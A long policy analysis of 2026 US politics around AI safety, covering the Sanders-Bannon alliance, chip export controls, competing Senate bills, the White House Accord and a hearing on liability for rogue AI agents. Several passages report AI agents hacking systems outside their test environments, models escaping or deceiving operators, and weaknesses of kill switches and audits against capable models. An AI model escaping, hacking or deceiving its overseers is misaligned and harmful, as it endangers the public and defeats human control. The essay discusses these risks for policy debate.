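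The 56% may reveal little about voters' views of AI itself. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe exit-poll questions about "AI data centers". People dislike data centers for reasons unrelated to loss of control, and a town could ban them without making any frontier model safer. In the UMass poll, 28% of respondents named environmental damage when asked to explain their views, and 15% named harm to their quality of life. Cygnal's founder told Mills' colleagues at a Newsweek event that people in focus groups called the centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance.

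The 56% figure also doesn't show that Republicans cared. If they cast 35% of the votes, Democrats and independents cast 65%, which is enough to account for the whole 56%. CBS does report that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, and voters sided with the industry's opponents in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But most of the Republicans who opposed a data centre still voted Republican for Congress.

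The exit poll also cannot show whether the issue made anyone switch parties, since voters who had already decided against Trump could name data centres as one more grievance. Reason, which favours building the centres, still argues that they hurt Republicans. It says the 3% figure understates their importance because people worry mainly about electricity prices, and a plurality in the same poll put the cost of living first. That is plausible, but lower bills might satisfy voters who are angry about electricity prices.

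## Where the allies disagree, and who objects to the alliance

People who dislike the AI companies can still disagree about what the government should do to them. On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day conference in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a democratic socialist, spoke just before Steve Bannon. Both attacked the billionaires who run the companies and warned of catastrophe. Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology, and wanted Trump to act without waiting for Congress.

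### The Pro-Human Assembly

The event was invitation-only, though the public affairs channel C-SPAN showed it live. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), a hostile commentary published by a Trotskyist news site, names many of the speakers. Those from the right included Senator Marsha Blackburn, Representative Chip Roy of Texas and Amy Kremer of Humans First, while those from the left included Senator Richard Blumenthal, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and the heads of several unions. Blackburn and Roy were sitting Republican members of Congress, a group the Pro-Human AI Declaration had failed to attract.

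*AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) describes a tense few days before the conference. Over the previous weekend, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised in an essay to rein in work on the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. On Monday, the day before the Assembly, Trump dismissed fears for humanity's survival as "a hoax" and rejected new federal rules.

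Sanders and Bannon, the two headline speakers, criticized the AI companies in similar terms. Sanders said a handful of the richest people in the world had made virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon accused the chief executives of wanting "to socialize all the risk" and keep the profits, and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, found a real desire to take on the companies but no clear way to do it. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged the two men's policy proposals to be far apart.

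### A treaty or a quarantine

At the Assembly, Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping. In May, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* had already asked both men to let leading scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour. It also asked them to make sure AI models are safe and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

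Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. His terms were "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

A treaty would require American companies to stop as well as Chinese ones, but it would need China's consent and some way for each government to check that the other was complying. A quarantine would not need China's consent, but it would restrain only China, leaving American companies free to carry on unless a separate law stopped them. A complete quarantine would presumably also end the scientific exchanges that Sanders put first on his list.

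Suppose American companies are a year ahead, and a quarantine slows Chinese companies to half the American pace. If the American companies kept going, after two years they would be two years ahead, and nothing would have slowed development of the systems that safety advocates fear most. If the American companies paused alone, the Chinese companies would catch up in two years instead of one. A quarantine could therefore allow a longer American pause, but a lasting one would still need an agreement with China.

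International agreements and export controls can be combined up to a point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, calls for the United States to pursue both international agreements and "policies such as export controls". But the two would conflict in negotiations, where China would probably ask for access to chips in return for a pause. Sanders might have to consider that request, while Bannon has already ruled it out.

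### Congress or the president

Bannon preferred executive action by Trump, while Sanders wanted Congress to act. Bannon told the Assembly that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", and he had a point about timing, since the House was due to leave Washington two days later and not return until after the November elections.

However, the next president can revoke an executive order, as Trump revoked Biden's. An order also cannot create new crimes, so the prison terms that Sanders and Casar propose would need an act of Congress. Trump, whom Bannon wanted to act, had called the danger a hoax the day before, and two weeks later he signed the voluntary Accord with the AI companies.

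Sanders depends on Trump as well, because only the president can negotiate with Xi. A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting. If every senator voted and all 47 Democrats were in favour, it would still need 20 Republicans, the same number needed to override a veto. Democrats are not united behind Sanders either. Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about his proposal to pause AI, and none embraced it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, replied: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

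Bannon's preference also seems to conflict with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he endorsed. One of its principles is that decisions about AI's role in transforming society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree", in the words of the Future of Life Institute. Bannon could answer that he endorsed only the spirit of the text, or that voters elected Trump.

### Positions on six issues

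None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions China, chips, a treaty or data centres, so its signatories could endorse it without settling any of these questions. The partners' positions must be inferred from their campaigns and speeches. On the safety side, for example, Team Human's online petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers.

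| Issue | Safety groups | Populist conservatives | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Several want talks about loss of control | Bannon wants a complete technological break; Geoffrey Miller hopes to persuade Xi of the danger | Little |
| Chip exports | The Alliance for Secure AI supports controls | Bannon wants no sales; a Hawley bill would ban trade in AI technology | Strong |
| Treaty | Team Human and Nate Soares want international limits | Miller wants a global ban; Bannon proposes a quarantine | Partial |
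| Executive action | Mostly seek laws, but Brendan Steinhauser signed the letter asking Trump for model reviews | Bannon prefers it; Hawley works through bills | On reviews of new models |
| Data centres | No common position; the AI Policy Network wants security rules | Bannon and Humans First want limits | Little |
| Military use of AI | The Future of Life Institute warns about automated weapons | No common position | On weapons of mass destruction |

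The entry on weapons of mass destruction is based on the declaration, which opposes designing AI systems that can control such weapons. Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed the declaration, but neither has campaigned on the issue.

Views differ within each side. Miller hopes to convince the Chinese leadership, which puts him closer to Sanders than to Bannon on this issue. Safety groups also differ, since a group can lobby for chip controls without campaigning for a treaty.

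Populist conservatives have more in common with Sanders than with most safety groups on data centres. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres, which Sanders's office said would "slow down the development of AI", according to Fox News. Senator Mark Warner, who wrote the job-reporting bill with Hawley, called the moratorium "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. The World Socialist Web Site reports that Humans First was running a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" bus tour.

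A national moratorium on new data centres would interest safety advocates because it might slow the training of frontier models, while a county ban mostly moves construction elsewhere. A national moratorium could also increase the pressure on chip export controls. If American companies could not open new data centres, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would have more reason to look for buyers abroad, including in China.

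### Chip controls up to December 2026

The partners agree most clearly on chip exports, and many of them oppose Trump on the issue. After he allowed limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Jim Banks of Indiana planned a bill to ban sales of certain AI chips to the country. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that Warren announced the bill after meeting Amodei, who had also called for restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that by March Nvidia had approval from the US and Chinese governments to sell advanced chips to China, and that smuggling was a further problem.

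Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that the country needed a law to keep American AI chips from China. Mast wanted to "stay ahead" in a race with no end date, according to *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

The administration tightened the rules with a measure that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule comes close to Bannon's demand for no "free ride", but it addresses remote use of chips and is not the ban on sales that he wants.

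Meanwhile a scandal involving Nvidia was drawing in the White House. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Congress was then considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. The Washington Sun's headline, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), suggests that even on this issue Republicans were reluctant to act without Trump.

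The partners want the same chip controls for different reasons. Mast wants to win the AI race, and Bannon wants a break with the Chinese Communist Party. A safety advocate may want to slow the second-placed country so that the leader has time to be careful. All three reasons support the same chip bill, but they lead to different answers on what American companies should do with the lead it protects.

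### Objections from the left

The World Socialist Web Site accuses Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". It points out that Kremer's earlier group, Women for America First, organised the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, before Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. It also complains that Max Tegmark, who hosted the Assembly, introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical language.

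The site regards Sanders and the unions as part of the establishment too, so few progressives would accept its whole argument. But someone who admires Sanders could share the worry about Bannon. In July 2026, Bannon urged listeners to treat an upcoming Trump speech as the basis for a "national security emergency executive order" on elections, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon says Trump's Thursday night speech must be a “predicate”* (2026). If the Assembly made him look like a reasonable elder statesman on AI, it could also lend some credibility to his campaign for emergency powers.

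Sanders replied that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". He called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", and Bannon acknowledged that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion" of the president. Bannon already had a large audience before any safety group approached him, so the Assembly probably added little to his reach.

This reply is a better argument for seeking the same votes as Bannon than for sharing a stage with him. The two camps had helped defeat the moratorium with largely separate campaigns, and nobody has shown that back-to-back speeches sway Republican senators more than separate ones. The best evidence in favor of the joint event is that Blackburn and Roy attended.

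Critics in AI ethics and technology policy object more to the ideas behind the alliance than to its members. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, compares the belief in a coming superintelligence to a cult that serves the billionaires who hold it. She says that many conclusions drawn from this belief, such as the claim that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, are now wrongly treated as settled fact. On this view, a coalition that warns churches and union members about superintelligence is promoting the industry's own story. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) mentions a similar argument, that talk of doom is another form of hype and distracts from AI's present effects.

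Blaszczyk (2025) warned in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* that politicians and companies can easily co-opt humanist language. He wrote this five months before the declaration, but "pro-human" is the kind of phrase he had in mind, since hardly anyone would call themselves anti-human.

The declaration does contain demands that a company could not adopt for show, such as criminal penalties for executives. The Assembly also covered present harms. One session was on AI's bias against women, and in another, two parents whose children died by suicide described the children's harmful conversations with chatbots. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the AI industry, endorsed the declaration alongside Bannon, so this camp is divided too. None of this addresses Maréchal's objection to the idea of superintelligence itself. Anyone who thinks superintelligence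 is a fantasy has little reason to accept unwelcome allies to prevent it.

### Objections from safety advocates

Some safety advocates fear that the alliance will make AI a partisan issue. Starr's worry about polarisation applies as much to partners on the left as to Bannon. On 29 April 2026 Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol. Tegmark and the safety researcher David Krueger took part, and Krueger said the field was in "acute crisis", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported.

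Sanders defended bringing American and Chinese scientists together. If Trump could sit down with Xi, he said in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), leading scientists from the two countries could do the same. But The Daily Wire, a conservative site, quoted Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale as saying that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back. Republicans who hear this may come to see a pause as a Chinese aim, even if Bannon tells them otherwise.

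Tegmark joked at the April event about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Having allies on both the left and the right might keep the movement from being identified with one party, but it could also make each side distrust the movement because of its ties to the other. Opinion polls can't show which effect is stronger, because the parties were already diverging on AI for other reasons.

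The alliance may also hurt safety researchers' credibility. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) treats beliefs about superintelligence as functionally religious, and argues that people with apocalyptic views of AI have disproportionate influence over political leaders. Safety researchers can respond by pointing to experiments, but this is harder when they share a platform with people who call AI blasphemous, even though those people's theology has no bearing on the experiments.

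Some also doubt that Bannon is reliable. His advice to Trump at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 centred on China, Iran, Big Tech and tariffs, and he ranked Trump with Washington and Lincoln as one of the three greatest Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference*. He might therefore accept a weak AI measure if Trump offered it together with something Bannon wanted more.

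Bannon's record since then is better than this suggests. In March 2026 he attacked the administration's spending on AI infrastructure (AlterNet, *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*). On 2 December, during the Nvidia scandal, he complained on his podcast about Trump's "dumpster fire" (Hilden 2026, *Steve Bannon finally fed up with Trump’s ‘dumpster fire’*). He plainly criticises the president, but it is less clear that this changes what the president does, which matters because Bannon wants the president to make the policy.

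The practical argument for the alliance is that Congress cannot pass an ordinary bill without votes from both parties. Some advocates would prefer a looser arrangement, with no common platform, in which left and right support the same bills but each make their own case. Nobody would then have to pretend to be a conservative or a progressive. The movement would lose some publicity, but opponents of the moratorium defeated it in a similar way.

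### Objections from the right

Many conservatives fear that warnings about AI will lead to a much bigger government, and the Sanders–Casar bill gives them good reason. It would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier models and enforce a ban on superintelligence, and it would pause all development of advanced AI until the agency was running and had clear rules. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress would "potentially" need to set guardrails, but on the day of the Assembly he rejected a moratorium, saying, "We will lose the race."

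Populists answer that the companies already have more power over ordinary people than a regulator would. A contributor to The Blaze who supports limited government and free markets completely agreed with an article by Sanders on AI, writing that the real divide is between citizens and "the systems built to control them". But the same reasoning could make a conservative wary of the new agency, which would be another such system.

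Trump complicated this argument in June 2026 when he proposed to make the AI companies "a partnership in this revolution". Fortune (2026) noted that Sanders had proposed something similar days earlier. Conservatives who fear a merger of government and AI companies therefore cannot assume that defeating Sanders would prevent it.

Other conservatives suspect that regulation would protect the biggest companies, which can afford it. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei asked for transparency rules and outside audits in his essay and his largest rivals endorsed it. If an audit cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter. A law can avoid this by covering only the largest models or developers, as Hawley and Blumenthal's frontier bill tries to do. The declaration's signatories also oppose AI monopolies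 and undue company influence over the rules, but their opposition does not stop lobbyists from shaping the text of a bill.

### What a draft law would bring into the open

The allies can set aside most of these disagreements when they campaign for one narrow demand. Senators who admire Trump can join those who despise him in voting to strike a preemption clause. A chip bill has the same effect whether its supporters want to win an AI race or stop it. Bannon and Steinhauser have already jointly asked for reviews of new models. Such campaigns can avoid disputes over religion, data centres and when superintelligence will arrive, as long as the bills don't address them.

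For a law to pause or ban advanced AI, by contrast, lawmakers would have to decide what happens if China carries on. They could make the American pause conditional on a Chinese one, which would give Beijing a veto over American safety rules. They could also make it unconditional, as Sanders and Casar do, and face Johnson's objection. Bannon might accept an unconditional pause if the quarantine came first, but the bill would then have to define success for the quarantine, which is hard to measure because of smuggling.

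The allies would also disagree about enforcement. A populist who distrusts federal agencies might want the president to decide when a system is too dangerous, but Sanders would be very unlikely to give Trump that power. Safety groups would probably accept either arrangement if whoever decided had technical staff and could not easily be overruled. These conditions favour an agency with some independence, the arrangement a populist is least likely to trust.

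The definition of superintelligence would matter more in Sanders and Casar's bill than it did in the open letters. The bill would cover any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A strict regulator could apply that definition to some models already on sale in late 2026. Because the bill would have the agency supervise the destruction of such systems, companies would contest the definition, and voters who use the products might join them.

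The allies have probably talked least about whether a ban on superintelligence should cover the military. According to its summary, the bill would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but a court or a president might not count the Pentagon as an entity. Safety advocates would want it covered, because an uncontrollable system is no safer in a military laboratory. Conservatives who support chip controls to stay ahead of China would find it hard to tell the armed forces not to use that lead, and a national security exemption would be the easiest way to win their votes.

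## The White House accord and the Senate talks of September 2026

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Several other current and former employees of the two companies publicly expressed similar fears, and within a week members of both parties were promoting AI bills, Solender reported.

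The alarm gave the alliance its best chance so far of getting a federal law on frontier models, but this would be harder than defeating the moratorium. In July 2025 populist senators only had to get a clause deleted, and Trump kept quiet. Now they needed Congress to pass a law while he publicly opposed it.

### The bills on offer

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September demanding a vote on S. 2938, their bill for federal testing of the largest models. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems. When they introduced the bill a year earlier, their public statements had been about jobs, civil liberties and national security. The letter was about AI agents doing what their makers never intended, which is much closer to what safety advocates fear. The incidents probably explain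 the change better than lobbying does, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases of models reaching systems outside their test environments.

Hawley spoke more carefully about the president. He said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

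John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a more powerful bill without him, working with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Stan relays the terms from a Reuters report that relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return, federal law would override state AI laws.

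This put the partners in an awkward position. S. 2938 leaves state laws alone but gives nobody the power to stop a release. The negotiators' draft included that power, but accepting the draft meant giving up the state laws that safety groups and populists had defended together for more than a year. Cruz also described the aim more narrowly than a safety advocate would, as preventing catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text had followed his description, it might not have covered a model that deceived its operators but helped nobody build a weapon.

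Four other proposals were in circulation:

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing programme, with no power to refuse a release |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws |
| Frontier Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R), Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
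| House kill-switch bill | Rep. Ted Lieu (D), Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R) | Off-switch for powerful models; Homeland Security could order shutdowns |
| Senate kill-switch bill | Sen. John Kennedy (R) | Off-switch that companies control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced AI until a new agency is running |

Hawley is the only Republican in the table who had worked closely with the alliance. The employees' warnings revived several existing proposals, so mainstream Republicans were taking up catastrophic risk without prompting from Bannon or Hawley. That is good news for safety advocates, but it suggests that the populist partnership mattered less to the September bills than to the fight over the moratorium.

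The camps also overlapped. Trahan promoted the Frontier Act at the Pro-Human Assembly, although Roll Call noted that its preemption clause had made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. She told the audience it should "just be the start". She also argued for putting AI safety work in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies. S. 2938 would put testing in the Department of Energy, which is used to working in secret.

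Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to take the quickest route by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. In Everett and Gold (2026), *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, he admitted that he did not know whether anyone would. His bill had the fewest likely opponents because it would leave companies in control of the switch. That would help if a company noticed a fault and wanted to stop. Lieu and Moran's version also covers companies that would rather keep going. Neither switch is much use against a model that has already copied itself to someone else's computers, or one capable enough to get around the switch, which is the case safety advocates worry about most.

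Cruz blocked a Democratic bill that would have required 45 days' access to new models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access voluntarily, so the dispute was probably mainly about whether to make it compulsory.

### Trump's position before the accord

The president had already turned down a milder version of what the populists wanted. On 18 May, Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) described the letter from Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser and others, who wanted AI models to need approval before release. Three days later Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order that would have set up government testing of advanced models. David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played key roles in talking him out of it, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*.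 Axios reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

On 14 September, in the social media post that overshadowed the Pro-Human Assembly, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that China's president had said he would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

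The first of these points has some merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators later that month that civil courts could use existing rules against unfair and deceptive trade practices, together with state injury law, to hold AI companies to account. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and they don't require a developer to show anyone a dangerous model before releasing it.

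Other Republicans took positions between dismissing the issue as a hoax and creating a new regulator. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the companies "can self-police", and that he and Trump were summoning their leaders to the White House. Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium in 2025, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress "could codify some" of the results. The accord that Trump signed two weeks later follows this plan quite closely.

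### Three weeks of talks

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the negotiators' bill as early as the following week. By the next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was describing a dispute over how far the bill should go and predicting a difficult path for it, though the bill was still the most likely route to action that year.

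According to Stan, the central dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Roll Call reported that Republicans generally wanted industry involved in any federal standard. The two positions could be compatible in a bill that only collected information, but they are much harder to reconcile if a failed test can stop a release, because whoever runs the tests then has a large say in which products reach the market.

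The day after Trump's post, Thune still called the bill "the right approach" but doubted it would get any traction. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI in any depth at their weekly policy lunch. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats urged Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. The House left for six weeks anyway.

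By the Senate's last week before the midterms, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," said Cruz, adding that he was frustrated (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

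### What the companies signed

Semafor published that report before dawn. Later that day, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

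1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they are supposed to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
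4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

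As written, the accord improves on S. 2938 in two respects. Its first layer applies during training, when a model could first become dangerous, whereas the bill's ban covers only release. The accord also has no computing threshold that would exempt efficient models. The president, who had just called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, signed a document that treats misaligned models as something companies must watch for.

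The weak point is the third layer, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but not whether they are good enough. For example, a company's only protection against escape might be an alarm that rings when a model tries to reach the internet. If the alarm rang every time, the company could pass the audit, even if a capable model could do serious damage before anyone responded. The auditor could complain that an alarm was not enough, but the company could ignore the complaint and still meet its commitment.

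The three approaches that mattered most in September divide up the work differently:

| | The Accord | S. 2938 | Senate negotiators' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | The company and an auditor it engages | Energy Department testers | In dispute |
| Who receives the findings | The company's board committee | The developer and Congress | Not settled |
| What a bad result leads to | The company fixes the problem | Advice to Congress | The government could block release |
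| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $1 million a day | Not settled |

The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. If a company advertised its outside audits and then skipped them, regulators could try to treat the claim as deceptive under the trade-practices law that Ohm mentioned. The penalty would be for the false statement to customers, so a company could avoid it by openly withdrawing from the accord.

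The accord's name is misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to write the new term into law. The accord is therefore about ordinary frontier models and contains no commitment on superintelligence as the Statement on Superintelligence used the term. If Congress agreed to the change, a bill to ban superintelligence would read, in the government's vocabulary, like a bill to ban AI. Its sponsors could define the term in the bill, but opponents could still easily attack it as a ban on AI.

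The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

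### How the populist allies responded

Hawley is the only one of the alliance's five best-known populist figures whose position can be stated with confidence. He opposed the president's approach. On the day of the signing he announced a bill to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and the next day he called for new regulation at a Senate hearing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

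Hawley had evidently planned the hearing before the accord was signed, so it was less of a reply to the accord than the dates suggest. OpenAI said that on Friday, four days before the signing, it had received his invitation for Sam Altman to testify, which Altman declined. Hawley did not drop the hearing after the White House ceremony, and he and Blumenthal had rejected industry-led evaluation in a letter before the accord existed.

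No public comment from Steve Bannon on the accord has come to light, so his position has to be inferred. At the Pro-Human Assembly two weeks earlier, he and Sanders had agreed that Washington was moving too slowly (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*). The letter he signed in May asked for compulsory review, which the accord does not provide. But he had also wanted Trump to act without waiting for Congress, and Trump had now done something like that. If Bannon did stay silent, that would be weak evidence that he approved, because he had attacked the administration in December over the Nvidia scandal.

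How Joe Allen, Marsha Blackburn and Glenn Beck received the accord is also unclear, and it would be a mistake to count them as either supporters or abstainers. Their earlier commitments all went further than the accord does:

- Allen objects to building a superintelligence even if its makers can control it, so better audits would not satisfy him.
- Blackburn had cosponsored S. 2938 and wanted model evaluations in her own national framework. She could treat the accord as a first step towards either, since it mentions later legislation.
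- Beck had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is missing from the accord.

Praise came from other parts of the right. Sacks and Vance side with the administration, and Sacks is the populists' favourite opponent. On the conservative site Townhall, *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (Bolt, 2026) gave the president the credit. Many conservative readers would now have heard that Trump had dealt with AI safety, so a populist ally who wanted a law would have to explain why the president's accord was not enough.

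### The hearing and the agent-liability bill

Hawley chaired the hearing on 30 September in a subcommittee of the Senate homeland security committee. Three of his five witnesses came from organisations well known to safety advocates: Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates dangerous capabilities; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the former OpenAI employee. The other two were Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company.

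This is one of the alliance's more concrete results. At Hawley's 2025 hearing on chatbots, the witnesses who moved senators were parents. A year later, most of his witnesses were people who study loss of control, and they could cite recent incidents. Hobbhahn recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use, with evaluators embedded in the companies, which goes beyond anything in S. 2938. He also wanted developers to preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works, so that investigators can trace what the agents did and why.

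The planned bill would make companies liable for the reckless design of AI agents and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley said it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, or to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. He argued, as he had for the AI LEAD Act, that an agent is a product and its makers should pay if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

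The AI LEAD Act leaves a gap when an agent escapes before release. The new bill could fill it, because a rule about reckless design could apply to an unsold agent. But recklessness, which usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, which would be enough under the AI LEAD Act.

If an escaped AI agent destroyed a hospital's records and the law required recklessness, the hospital's lawyers would need evidence of what the developer knew, such as a warning from its own staff. Under strict liability, which Ohm urged Congress to adopt for AI developers, they would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. Strict liability would hold even a careful company liable for bad luck, but it would also give careful companies a reason to take more precautions, and it would not depend on finding evidence of what they knew.

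Plaintiffs can sometimes point to evidence of recklessness. Basu noted that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A plaintiff would call that reckless, though the company could argue that the warnings were vague or concerned something else.

A recklessness rule can also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a risk they never wrote down is harder to use against them. The accord and Hawley's bill might work better together. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would all produce documents, and a company that ignored them would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about a risk. But this also gives companies a motive to keep their audits narrow, which the accord would let them do.

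The criminal part has a similar problem. Ohm told the senators that hacking and other laws could be hard to use because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. If a company told an agent to find a missing file, the agent might break into a government server to get it without anyone at the company intending the break-in. Hawley's bill would have to settle whose state of mind counts, but he had not published its text when he announced it.

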